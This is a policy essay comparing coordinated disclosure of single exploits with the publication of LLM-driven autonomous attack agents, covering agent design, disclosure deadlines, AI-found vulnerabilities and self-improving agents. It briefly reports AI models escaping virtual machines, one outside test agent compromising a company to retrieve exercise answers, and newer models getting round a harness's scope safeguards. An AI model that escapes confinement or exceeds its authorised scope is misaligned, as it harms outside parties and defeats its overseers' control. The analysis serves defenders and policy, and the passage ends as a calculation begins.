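# Publishing autonomous attack agents: how disclosure norms differ from those for single exploits

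## Exploits, attack tools and attack agents

An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of one flaw in a piece of software. An autonomous attack agent is a language model (a program that generates text and code) connected to other software so that it can look for flaws and break into systems with little human help. Security researchers publish both, usually to warn people or train defenders. They have argued since the 1990s about how to publish exploits and attack tools, and have developed some norms. Attack agents built on language models date only from 2023, and nobody has settled how well those norms suit them.

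### From a flaw to a toolbox

Thousands of offices might have the same keypad lock on their front doors. After a power cut, the lock returns to its factory code, 0000, and accepts it until somebody sets a new one.

That behaviour is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. It is one even though the keypad works as its designer intended. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, covers design and configuration choices as well as defects, if they let somebody violate a security policy, written or unwritten. NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weak procedures, so a caretaker's failure to reset the code after power cuts would qualify.

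The exploit is the instruction to wait for a power cut and type 0000. It opens every lock of this make that nobody has reset, but does not work on other makes. Suppose an engineer films herself opening her own office door this way and posts the video so that the maker cannot dismiss the problem. The video is a proof of concept, an exploit published to show that a vulnerability is real. The nearest official term is NIST's *technical vulnerability information*, a detailed description of a weakness with the steps or code for exploiting it.

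A scanner does less than an exploit. It is like someone who walks down the street and writes down which doors have the faulty keypad, without trying any of them. Penetration testing goes further. The owner of a building hires a tester to get in, by the keypad or any other agreed route, and report how. Without the owner's permission, this would be burglary. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) makes the same distinction. A vulnerability assessment normally runs automatically and only lists vulnerabilities, while a penetration tester explores the system by hand and exploits the vulnerabilities found. This takes considerable manual work. Testers write exploits to fit the target, adapt existing tools and repeat many tedious steps because, as *PenForge* (2026) notes, no two systems have quite the same design.

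An exploit framework takes over some of that work. It is software that collects many exploits and lets a human operator choose and run them. Metasploit is the best-known framework, and Nessus is the best-known scanner. Both are predictable, in that running either one twice on the same target usually produces much the same output, though the occasional unstable target is an exception. A framework contains only the exploits its maintainers have added, and a person still has to choose the target.

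An attack agent is given a goal, such as retrieving a file from an internal server, and chooses the steps itself. If one way in fails, it can try another, and it may use a credential found on one system to get into the next. Its developer doesn't need to know the target's defenses in advance.

### The parts of an attack agent

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own name for this class of software, "agentic offensive framework". CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) defines it as a framework, driven by a language model, whose agents automate stages of an attack. The same alert adds that such frameworks leave attackers' techniques and the vulnerabilities they aim at unchanged; what rises is the speed, the number of targets and the variety of routes tried. (CISA and the FBI currently write "super intelligence" where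 others write "artificial intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces the wording to an executive order, and it implies nothing about how capable an agent is.)

An agent has four parts, described most fully in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents for both attack and defence.

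The model is the part of an attack agent that produces plans and commands. On its own, it returns one response to one prompt and does not execute the commands.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is ordinary code around the model. It sends the model a goal and a description of the situation, reads the reply as an action, carries it out and sends back the result. It repeats this cycle, often many times. The harness also contains the prompts, which are standing instructions for how the model should do the job. Some harnesses run several copies of the model this way, with one planning and the others doing specialised work.

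Tools are anything the harness can run for the model, such as a command line, a web browser or a search engine. They can also include scanners and exploit frameworks, so an agent operates the older software more than it replaces it.

Memory carries information from one step to the next. The simplest form is the text that still fits into the model's prompt. Longer jobs need a store outside the model. For example, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes PentestAgent, which keeps its findings in a searchable database so that they stay available through all the stages of an attack.

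The model and the harness can come from different people. ARTEX, an open-source agent that attackers began using in 2026, ships without a model, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Users connect it to a model from an outside provider.

The human's role depends on the system. In PentestGPT, an early system, the model proposed each step, and a person typed in the commands and fed back the results. Such arrangements are now unusual in research. Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 5 describe a system that needs a person at particular decision points, and 8 describe one that a person monitors or whose outcomes a person approves. Real attackers have kept a somewhat larger role. In the campaigns documented up to December 2026, humans still chose the targets and oversaw the runs, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns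 Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

Requiring a human to approve each step lets an honest tester stop an agent that strays onto somebody else's network. Happe and colleagues point out that this protects only against accidents, since an attacker would approve each step.

### Three stages, 2023 to 2026

Happe and colleagues divide the history of these agents into three stages. The first came in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT the previous November. Security specialists began to use language models to gather public information about a target or to get advice during a test. A few already tried to have the models work without a human. Most models at the time weren't capable enough. GPT-3.5 had little skill at hacking, though GPT-4 showed promise. Connecting a model to other software was also tedious.

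Tool calling, a standard format in which a model can request that a program run, removed that obstacle in 2024. It made harnesses much easier to write, so a great many agents appeared. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, followed at the beginning of 2025. With these models, the research prototypes cochise and Incalmo could match junior penetration testers. By the end of this second stage, researchers were comparing agents with working professionals outside the laboratory, as in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

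The third stage began with general-purpose models released from about November 2025. Existing agents got much better when their users connected them to these models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had no special training for security work. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic restricted access to it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, in the same month. Amazon had begun selling an autonomous penetration-testing service in March.

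Criminals soon used agents too. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a 2026 case, described by Google's threat researchers, in which attackers used agents to break into a cloud system and then to plan, build and run a campaign of mass password theft, all within six hours. JadePuffer appeared in July. Happe and colleagues call it the first documented ransomware operation (an attack that holds a victim's data hostage for money) that a language model carried out entirely. ARTEX came out the same month.

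### Three senses of "improve"

Some published agents improve over time, and people mean at least three things by that.

An agent may adapt within a single run, for example by sending a different request after one fails. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of any password or key found along the way, among the signs by which defenders can recognise an agent. In the review by Nie and colleagues, 32 of the 100 papers describe learning within a run. This learning need not carry over to the next run, so an agent that finds a password doesn't work and tries another way in may start with the same password next time.

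An agent may also improve from one run to the next, by storing lessons, rewriting parts of its own code, or having its experience used to train the model further. Only this is self-improvement in the strict sense, and it was still rare in the literature up to March 2026. Nie and colleagues found 3 papers on systems that store successful runs for later use and 2 on systems that turn experience into new training data. Another 9 papers describe systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a system practises in a simulated environment and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. These systems include a tester of web interfaces and an agent that defends networks. CurriculumPT, one of the attack agents in the review, works through penetration-testing tasks from easy to hard and reuses the strategies that succeeded.

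*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much an attack agent gains by revising itself. After failed attempts on a target, its agent revises its own harness, but not the model's weights, and tries again. Because any agent will solve more targets with more tries, Fan and colleagues gave the unrevised agent 16 tries at each target, counted a success if any of them worked, and held the self-revising version to the same budget. Across four models and four sets of practice targets, the self-revising version's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher on average, with gains ranging from 5 to 39 points. Repetition does not explain these gains, because the unrevised agent gained only 1.4 points between its fourth try and its sixteenth. However, the self-revising agent improves on one target at a time. Fan and colleagues contrast this design with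 methods that carry experience from many tasks to new ones, which is closer to what most people mean by "self-improving".

The third sense requires no learning by the agent, because its owner simply switches it to a stronger model. Happe and colleagues cite a 16- to 25-fold improvement for cochise with the newer models. This is hard to compare with the figure of 13.6 points. If it refers to the share of tasks solved, cochise must have started at about 6% or less, since a 16-fold rise from a higher share would exceed 100%. The improvement is still large, and it required no work from the person who wrote the harness. An agent that cannot improve itself can therefore be much more dangerous a year after publication than on the day it was published.

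### What an author can publish

Someone who has built an attack agent has several separate things to publish or hold back.

| Item | What it contains | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Success rates and the kinds of target | Knowledge that the thing works, and roughly how well; nothing to run |
| Paper | The design and the experiments | Enough for a skilled reader to rebuild the agent, with effort |
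| Prompts | The standing instructions to the model | The author's method in a form that fits into another harness |
| Run logs | Every step of an attempt, with the system's responses | For defenders, a picture of an attack; for builders, examples to learn or train from |
| Harness code | The program around the model | A working agent, once the reader supplies a model |
| Trained weights | The parameters of a model adapted to the task | A capable model that runs on the reader's own machines |

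These items are only roughly in order of increasing usefulness to an attacker. Prompts are more important than they seem, because Happe and colleagues liken building an agent to teaching penetration-testing methods to students, and much of that teaching is in the prompts. Run logs can also matter more than they seem to. Cyber-Zero, a system in the review by Nie and colleagues, reconstructs step-by-step records from public write-ups of hacking contests and uses them to train better security agents. Complete logs of successful runs are presumably also good enough for such training.

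The maker of a closed model can watch for abuse and refuse requests, because users reach the model through the maker's service. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without that supervision. This mattered less until recently, because only closed models were good enough to drive an autonomous agent, but Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small local models come close.

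Researchers have mostly favoured releasing attack agents, or at least have not strongly opposed it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on such agents. Researchers released the code for 39% of the prototypes and published attack prompts, but not the full code, for another 11%, so half the prototypes came with something an attacker could use directly. For 7%, they said that they were withholding the code for security reasons or would share it only with selected people. Of the papers, 57% mention that the work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harm as well as protection, so unawareness does not explain the pattern.

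Fan and colleagues released CyberEvolver, a self-improving agent, along with the software for testing it. Anyone publishing such an agent must also choose whether to release it as it was before its first run or with whatever it has since stored or rewritten. The later version may be much more useful to a stranger.

An author who publishes an attack agent has at least six things to decide about, whereas an exploit normally involves only one, and the main argument is over when to publish it. What duties does the author have for each part of an agent release, and do they differ from the duties of publishing an exploit?

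## How a single exploit is disclosed

Someone who finds a single flaw has much clearer duties than someone who publishes an attack agent. The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. The main alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the flaw to everyone at once.

### From report to publication

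Suppose the engineer who filmed herself opening the keypad lock had followed coordinated disclosure. She would have checked which models had the flaw, then written privately to the lock's maker, enclosing the video as evidence. Someone who finds a software flaw reports it to the vendor's security team or through a private form, like the one GitHub, a large host of open-source code, offers projects. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes record use of that form. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

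Once the flaw is reported, the vendor has a set period to reproduce it, write a fix and release it. The vendor then publishes an advisory listing the affected versions, normally under a CVE number, an identifier from a shared catalogue that gives each flaw a common name. The technical details come last, along with the proof of concept if the finder publishes one.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, changed its disclosure deadlines on November 13, 2026. According to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), the team now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Previously, a vendor had up to 90 days to fix the flaw, and users then had another 30 to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. A vendor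 that finishes on day 85 now leaves its users 5 days instead of 30.

There are few exceptions. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes after 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. It can also withhold details whose release would cause very widespread harm, and has done so five times in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

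Anthropic, whose models now find flaws in bulk, is cutting its disclosure deadlines faster. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a fix before it shares full technical details, while Silvanovich thinks such a delay no longer serves a purpose.

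Disclosure policies also differ in how they treat severity. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines because it affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Severity can also support either a shorter or a longer deadline, since a severe flaw makes it more urgent for the vendor to act but also makes publication more harmful if the vendor fails to act in time.

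Full disclosure amounts to a deadline of zero days. Its advocates argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can often protect themselves by switching something off, and that vendors neglect problems that nobody else can see. The drawback is that everybody learns of the flaw before a fix exists. Project Zero's rule is a compromise that gives the vendor a head start but doesn't let it prevent publication by doing nothing.

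This process assumes that an identifiable vendor can change the product, that a fix is possible in roughly the time allowed, and that the exploit can do less harm as the fix spreads. Once every office has replaced its keypad, the engineer's video is harmless, but if nobody can replace the keypads, waiting 90 days only postpones the burglaries. Anthropic thinks two further assumptions behind the old 90-day window have failed, namely that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

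### Evidence on patches and attacks

Publishing a flaw seems to make vendors fix it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, published in 2010, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to see when vendors released fixes. A vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment once the flaw was public. The data come from the early 2000s, when many vendors had little other reason to hurry. Publicity presumably has less effect on a vendor that is already working as fast as possible.

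Disclosing a flaw also attracts attackers. In the 2012 study *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras searched antivirus and download records from 11 million computers for exploits of flaws that later became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks that had been aimed at a few targets became widespread, and their number rose by a factor of up to about 100,000. This doesn't prove that disclosure did more harm than good, since it also gave people a chance to stop attacks that had gone unnoticed.

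Those 18 flaws were unusual in any case. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) followed 25,159 flaws published between 2016 and 2018 and found evidence of exploitation within a year for only 3.7% of them. In its model, a public proof of concept multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 4.5, holding the flaw's other recorded features constant. Some of this increase is probably selection, because researchers like to write proofs of concept for the same flaws that attackers want.

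Attackers have become much faster since then. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time between a fix and the first known exploitation of the flaw at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at 5 days for 2023. The vulnerability-data company VulnCheck counted 884 flaws that were newly found to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE record appeared. Only a much shorter disclosure deadline might have helped the people attacked before that day.

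These figures cover only the flaws that attackers use, which remain a small minority. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, lists 57,883 flaws published in the first eight months of 2026 and 674 added to catalogues of exploited flaws. Its operators warn against dividing one number by the other, because the count of published flaws grew partly as more organisations gained the right to issue CVE numbers.

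### Proofs of concept when AI can write exploits

An attacker can learn from a fix roughly where the flaw was. Turning that clue into a working exploit used to take an expert days or weeks, and that delay made withholding a proof of concept useful. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the delay remains. They gave Claude Mythos Preview a set of N-days (public flaws that some users have not yet fixed), including 21 in Microsoft products. The model produced exploits for 18 of the 21, the first in 31 minutes, for less than $2,000 each, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*. Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or "less likely" for 14 of the flaws.

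Keeping quiet about a fix doesn't help much either. *Policy Pulse* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the disclosure group disclose.io, describes an August test in which the security company Trail of Bits had a preview version of an OpenAI model try to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to confine untrusted software. The model escaped three times, and two of the escapes relied partly on flaws that developers had already corrected in public code without recognising them as security problems.

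Silvanovich concludes that it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the fix appears. She adds that a period of supposed secrecy can make users feel safer than they are.

McKee, a director at the security company Rapid7, argues for publishing proofs of concept in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. Capable attackers will write their own exploits if a flaw is worth the trouble, he says, so withholding the code mainly deprives defenders. Security teams need it to find out whether their alarms go off and whether their other protections work. AI strengthens this argument, in McKee's view, because a security company can now feed a published exploit to a model and get detection rules within seconds. (Rapid7 owns Metasploit, the exploit framework, so it has a commercial interest in published exploits.)

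One argument against publishing is that some attackers can't write an exploit but can run one. McKee accepts that public code makes attacks more likely for this reason, and gives the example of React2Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used tool for building websites. In December 2025, attackers began using a public proof of concept and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. Even if a model can write detection rules in seconds, they are of little use to an organisation that takes a week to install them. However, this example doesn't show how many of those attacks would have happened anyway, with exploits the attackers wrote themselves.

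AI that writes exploits weakens both sides of this argument. Withholding a proof of concept protects few people if attackers can derive an exploit from the fix in an afternoon, and publishing it helps few if defenders can do the same. How much either choice matters therefore depends on who has access to a capable enough model. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so most attackers could not have repeated the June results at the time, and published exploit code would still have saved them a lot of work. A delay of some weeks after the fix, as in Anthropic's policy, therefore probably still protects some users, though it will protect fewer as models of that strength become more widely available.

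Unlike attackers, defenders can use a proof of concept to test whether a fix works. *Policy Pulse* reports that PaperCut, a maker of print-management software, released an emergency patch in August 2026 and had to replace it with a stronger one the same day, after working with outside researchers. However, a fix that stops the published exploit may not stop a different one. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) examined 524 stretches of testing in which an AI defender's work had stopped the original exploit. In 92 of them, or about 18%, another exploit still succeeded. This is not a failure rate for finished patches, because some of the stretches covered unfinished repairs and many came from the same sessions, but it is still a reason not to treat one failed exploit as proof of safety.

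### Thousands of flaws at once

Vendors and finders developed this procedure for a fairly small number of reports, few enough to discuss each one. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich cites this as a reason for a fixed deadline that needs no negotiation. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

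Much of the attention has gone to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Selected organisations use the restricted Mythos model to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic searches open-source projects. Outsiders can see only Anthropic's own reports, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and *Policy Pulse* recorded the August figures.

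| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Projects | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| August 26 | 2,300 | 392 | 421 | 18% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

Between the last two dates, Anthropic reported 2,787 more flaws and learned of 208 more fixes. Part of that gap is delay, because many of the reports were recent. The backlog before reporting is larger. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project) without that review, which leaves the checking to them.

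Public identifiers also lag behind reports. The dashboard lists 230 CVE records and 503 of GitHub's own advisories, 733 identifiers in total. Because one flaw can have both, at most about one in seven reported flaws has a public identifier. An organisation that decides what to patch by looking up CVE numbers will therefore miss most of the reported flaws.

Critics give a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts it at 217. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on the German technology site KIberblick, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger number therefore better measures how many flaws maintainers have repaired.

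VulnCheck makes a stronger point about danger. It found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and evidence that attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. This may mean that few of the flaws were useful to attackers, or that defenders fixed them first. VulnCheck also reports that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, and sees this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Such a sudden rise may partly reflect a change in how entries are recorded, but Anthropic also says that rediscovery is becoming more common.

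The totals imply that about 4,450 reported flaws had no known fix in early November. The threat of publication on a deadline is suited to vendors who are stalling. But hundreds of small projects, many of them run by volunteers, may lack the time to fix their flaws, and publishing on schedule would then expose their users without speeding up the fixes. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was keeping serious flaws private past its own 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

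AI does not yet clearly write fixes as fast as it finds flaws, though it may eventually. Heldt and colleagues had three AI systems try to exploit and repair the same 209 known flaws. One system, using GPT-5.5, exploited 201 and repaired 178. Another, using Claude Opus 4.7, exploited 167 and repaired 120. The third, using GPT-5.3-Codex, exploited 161 and repaired 175, a difference small enough to be chance.

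Anthropic's ledger adds a useful step to the old procedure. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code that is computed from the details but cannot be used to recover them. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic has not changed them. This lets a finder commit to a claim in public months before it is safe to explain it.

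### A flaw with no quick fix

Some flaws can't be fixed in 90 days, let alone 30. Anthropic's policy makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a technical standard that many products share. In those cases Anthropic agrees on a timetable with the vendor, though the hardest recent case had no single vendor.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every product that relies on it, and no vendor can patch them. The remedy is to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which consists of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The labs say the weaknesses don't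 affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

The labs reported first to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the statement names no affected algorithm. It also compares two official notices of December 2. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three agencies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. The notices can both be true if the danger is serious but not immediate, though outsiders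 cannot check this.

An ordinary advisory has to name the affected product so that users know what to update. Here, defenders can follow the advice to adopt the new standards without any details, so secrecy harms them less than usual. But an organisation with thousands of systems can't decide well which to move first without knowing which algorithms are weak. Adopting the new standards also doesn't undo all the harm. If the weaknesses affect encryption, and not only digital signatures, someone who has already copied encrypted messages may still be able to read them later.

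Anthropic has handled cryptographic results differently when nobody was relying on the broken method. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) explains an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser responded to the government's announcement with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess them and protect themselves, but she objects to slowing the research. She argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within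 one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The labs, which agree with her about the research, quote her in their own defence.

Her point about containment also limits how useful secrecy can be. If other people are likely to find the same mathematics, withholding it helps only until they do, and only if organisations use that time to replace the weak methods. Project Zero would have given a vendor the publication date on the first day. Anthropic and OpenAI have given a date for moving their own systems, but not for publishing what they found.

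## Where exploit disclosure fails for an agent

Coordinated disclosure works when somebody can fix a problem before everyone learns of it. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 had no single vendor, but they had a known remedy, and two large companies had said when they would finish adopting it. A developer deciding how to disclose an attack agent has less information to rely on, because an agent isn't tied to any one flaw.

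### Vendors, patches and dates

An exploit's author knows whom to warn and which patch to wait for. An agent's author gives it a goal and leaves it to find the flaws. Happe and colleagues call disclosing those flaws in advance "practically infeasible". The engineer with the keypad video had one lock maker to write to. If she had written a general course on getting into office buildings, she would have needed to warn every lock maker and every landlord with an unlocked back door.

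Agents also get in through weaknesses that have no vendor. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Vehent (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, entering through a service for checking on loan applications and a system that let employees work from their phones. The systems failed to check whether the person requesting a record was entitled to see it, a mistake that Vehent notes security engineers have been reporting for twenty years. If each institution ran its own version of these services, as seems likely, warning one would not have protected the others.

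A patch closes only one of an agent's routes, and the agent can then try another, such as a reused password. CISA's advice on attack agents lists five ways to reduce exposure, and only one is installing updates. The others are to take systems off the public internet, require logins that resist phishing, limit what each account may do, and divide networks into separate parts. Each organisation has to do these things for itself, and nobody can announce when all of them have finished.

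Choosing a publication date for an agent is hard. A 90-day deadline gives a vendor time to fix a specific flaw. If an agent's author waits 90 days without giving anybody access, no equivalent work gets done, and the models available at the end may be stronger than those at the start. Waiting does make sense if the agent comes with working exploits for unfixed flaws. The author can hold those exploits back until the fixes are out, as she would if publishing them separately.

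### Behaviour, impact and users

Happe and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing agents with older attack tools, which were limited in what they did, what they affected and who could use them. They argue that agents loosen all three limits at once, making their behaviour, impact and users indeterminate.

An agent's behaviour is indeterminate because it may act differently on each run with the same goal, and nobody can fully explain its choices beforehand or afterwards. The reason a model gives for an action may be made up after the fact. The agent's impact is open-ended because it chooses actions as it runs, and text planted on a website it visits could redirect it to attack somebody else. Pay-as-you-go models let people with little money or training run attacks that once took years of learning, during which testers also learned professional ethics. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond*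 (2026) warns that such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs.

Each of these has a precedent in an earlier tool. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unexpected input until something breaks, finds flaws that nobody predicted, but it needs substantial computing infrastructure and produces only a list of findings. Running the scanner Nessus in a power plant could have catastrophic effects on delicate control equipment, but few people can get into the plant, and testers there work under agreed rules. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but its maintainers choose the exploits and its operator chooses the target. In each case, the remaining limits made up for the missing one. Happe and colleagues argue that agents are the first class of attack tool for which this is not true.

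They are persuasive about the combination, but they overstate how separate the three properties are. They write that none follows from the others, yet trace open-ended impact partly to unpredictable behaviour. Some limits have also weakened without disappearing. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found that attackers set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. The choice of objective still limits the damage somewhat, as the choice of target does with Metasploit.

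An agent's author can't write an ordinary advisory because she doesn't know who is affected, and because the danger depends on strangers' intentions and on models that may not exist yet.

### When somebody changes the model

Happe and colleagues explore the last of these problems with a thought experiment. A toolmaker builds a penetration-testing agent with the best available safeguards against attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Later, a user swaps in a newer model, or the provider upgrades the old one. The toolmaker's code hasn't changed, but the new model gets around the safeguards, and the agent can now do things its maker never intended. Happe and colleagues stipulate that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this when the toolmaker built the agent.

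Happe and colleagues discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that everyone whose actions contributed to a harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. They are reluctant to blame the toolmaker on that basis, because it would mean judging an earlier decision by later knowledge. They conclude that the toolmaker helped cause the harm and may still have duties that come with the role, but that the case for blame is weaker.

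The conclusion depends heavily on the stipulation, which few real toolmakers could now meet. In 2023 someone might honestly have thought that language models would stay poor at hacking. By December 2026, anyone who builds an agent with a replaceable model can expect stronger models within months. The builder may not know how a stronger model will get past a particular safeguard, but can foresee that it could happen. That seems enough to oblige the builder to plan for it before publishing.

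One technical response is to put the safeguards where the model can't reach them. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes an agent whose limits are in the harness code, not the model's instructions. The model can use outside tools only through the harness, which checks for authorisation before any action that would change a system. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) run their agent on a separate machine from the one that executes its commands, so that the agent can't edit its own code or logs.

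Such designs make an honest tester safer when a new model arrives, but they do much less for everyone else, because anyone who downloads the source code can delete the checks. Isolation can also fail. Happe and colleagues cite the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and compromised an outside company's systems, apparently to retrieve the solution to the exercise they had been given.

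### How agents get stronger after release

An exploit published in 2020 still attacks the same flaw, on fewer machines each year, but a published agent can improve when it runs on newer models. Happe and colleagues report a 16- to 25-fold gain of this kind for Cochise, a research agent that Happe and Cito maintain. They cite the *Cochise* paper, whose current version gives the measure but not the factor. The measure is the number of user accounts that the agent fully compromised in a simulated company network. Because this is a count rather than a share of tasks solved, the gain could exceed 16-fold from any starting point.

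The baseline comes from Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), in which the agent compromised 11 accounts over six two-hour runs. The 2026 figures are averages of five runs per model.

| Models | Accounts per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o (2025) | 0.9 | $17.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 15.8 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 37.8 | $0.74 |

The gain with Gemini is about 17-fold by speed and 159-fold by cost per account. The gain with Claude is about 41-fold by speed and 24-fold by cost per account. Only Gemini's speed ratio and Claude's cost ratio fall between 16 and 25, so neither measure produces that range for both models.

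All four ratios probably overstate how much more skilful the agent became. An agent that takes over the server managing a network's accounts may get all the credentials stored there at once. Happe and Cito also reworked the harness between the two papers, so some of the gain may not be due to the models, and results varied a lot between runs. Still, the 2025 agent never got more than three accounts in a run, whereas with either newer model the agent took over the entire test network in three runs out of five.

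Falling prices also let more people afford to run an old agent. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, but not security. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites estimates for two mathematics tests that range from about 3-fold to 24-fold. The rate for hacking could be well outside that range.

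Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that the buyer's price per completed task has stopped falling. Models that reason at length produce more text per task, which has cancelled out the text's lower price. A buyer content with last year's performance can still get it for less each year, while one who always wants the newest reasoning model may pay as much per task as before. An attacker whose targets have last year's weaknesses can often make do with last year's performance and pay the lower price.

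None of the agents seen in real attacks up to early December 2026 is publicly known to improve itself. They adapt during an attack, and those that ship without a model, such as ARTEX, benefit when their owners connect them to a better one. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* (November 2026) describes frameworks that change their follow-up requests during an attack and succeed by making many attempts. Google Cloud's threat researchers describe PROMPTSPY, malware that uses a model to interpret the infected system's state and generate suitable commands. Neither account describes the software applying what it learned from one victim to the next.

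Investigators had a fair chance of noticing any self-improvement, because the security company CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX configuration files and session histories from the attackers' own servers, and Check Point saw inside operators' consoles. But an attacker could copy such histories and train a model on them elsewhere, out of investigators' sight. No cases are known so far, but that may change, since researchers have already published self-improving agents such as CyberEvolver.

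### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows how these differences affect the total harm. All the figures in it are invented.

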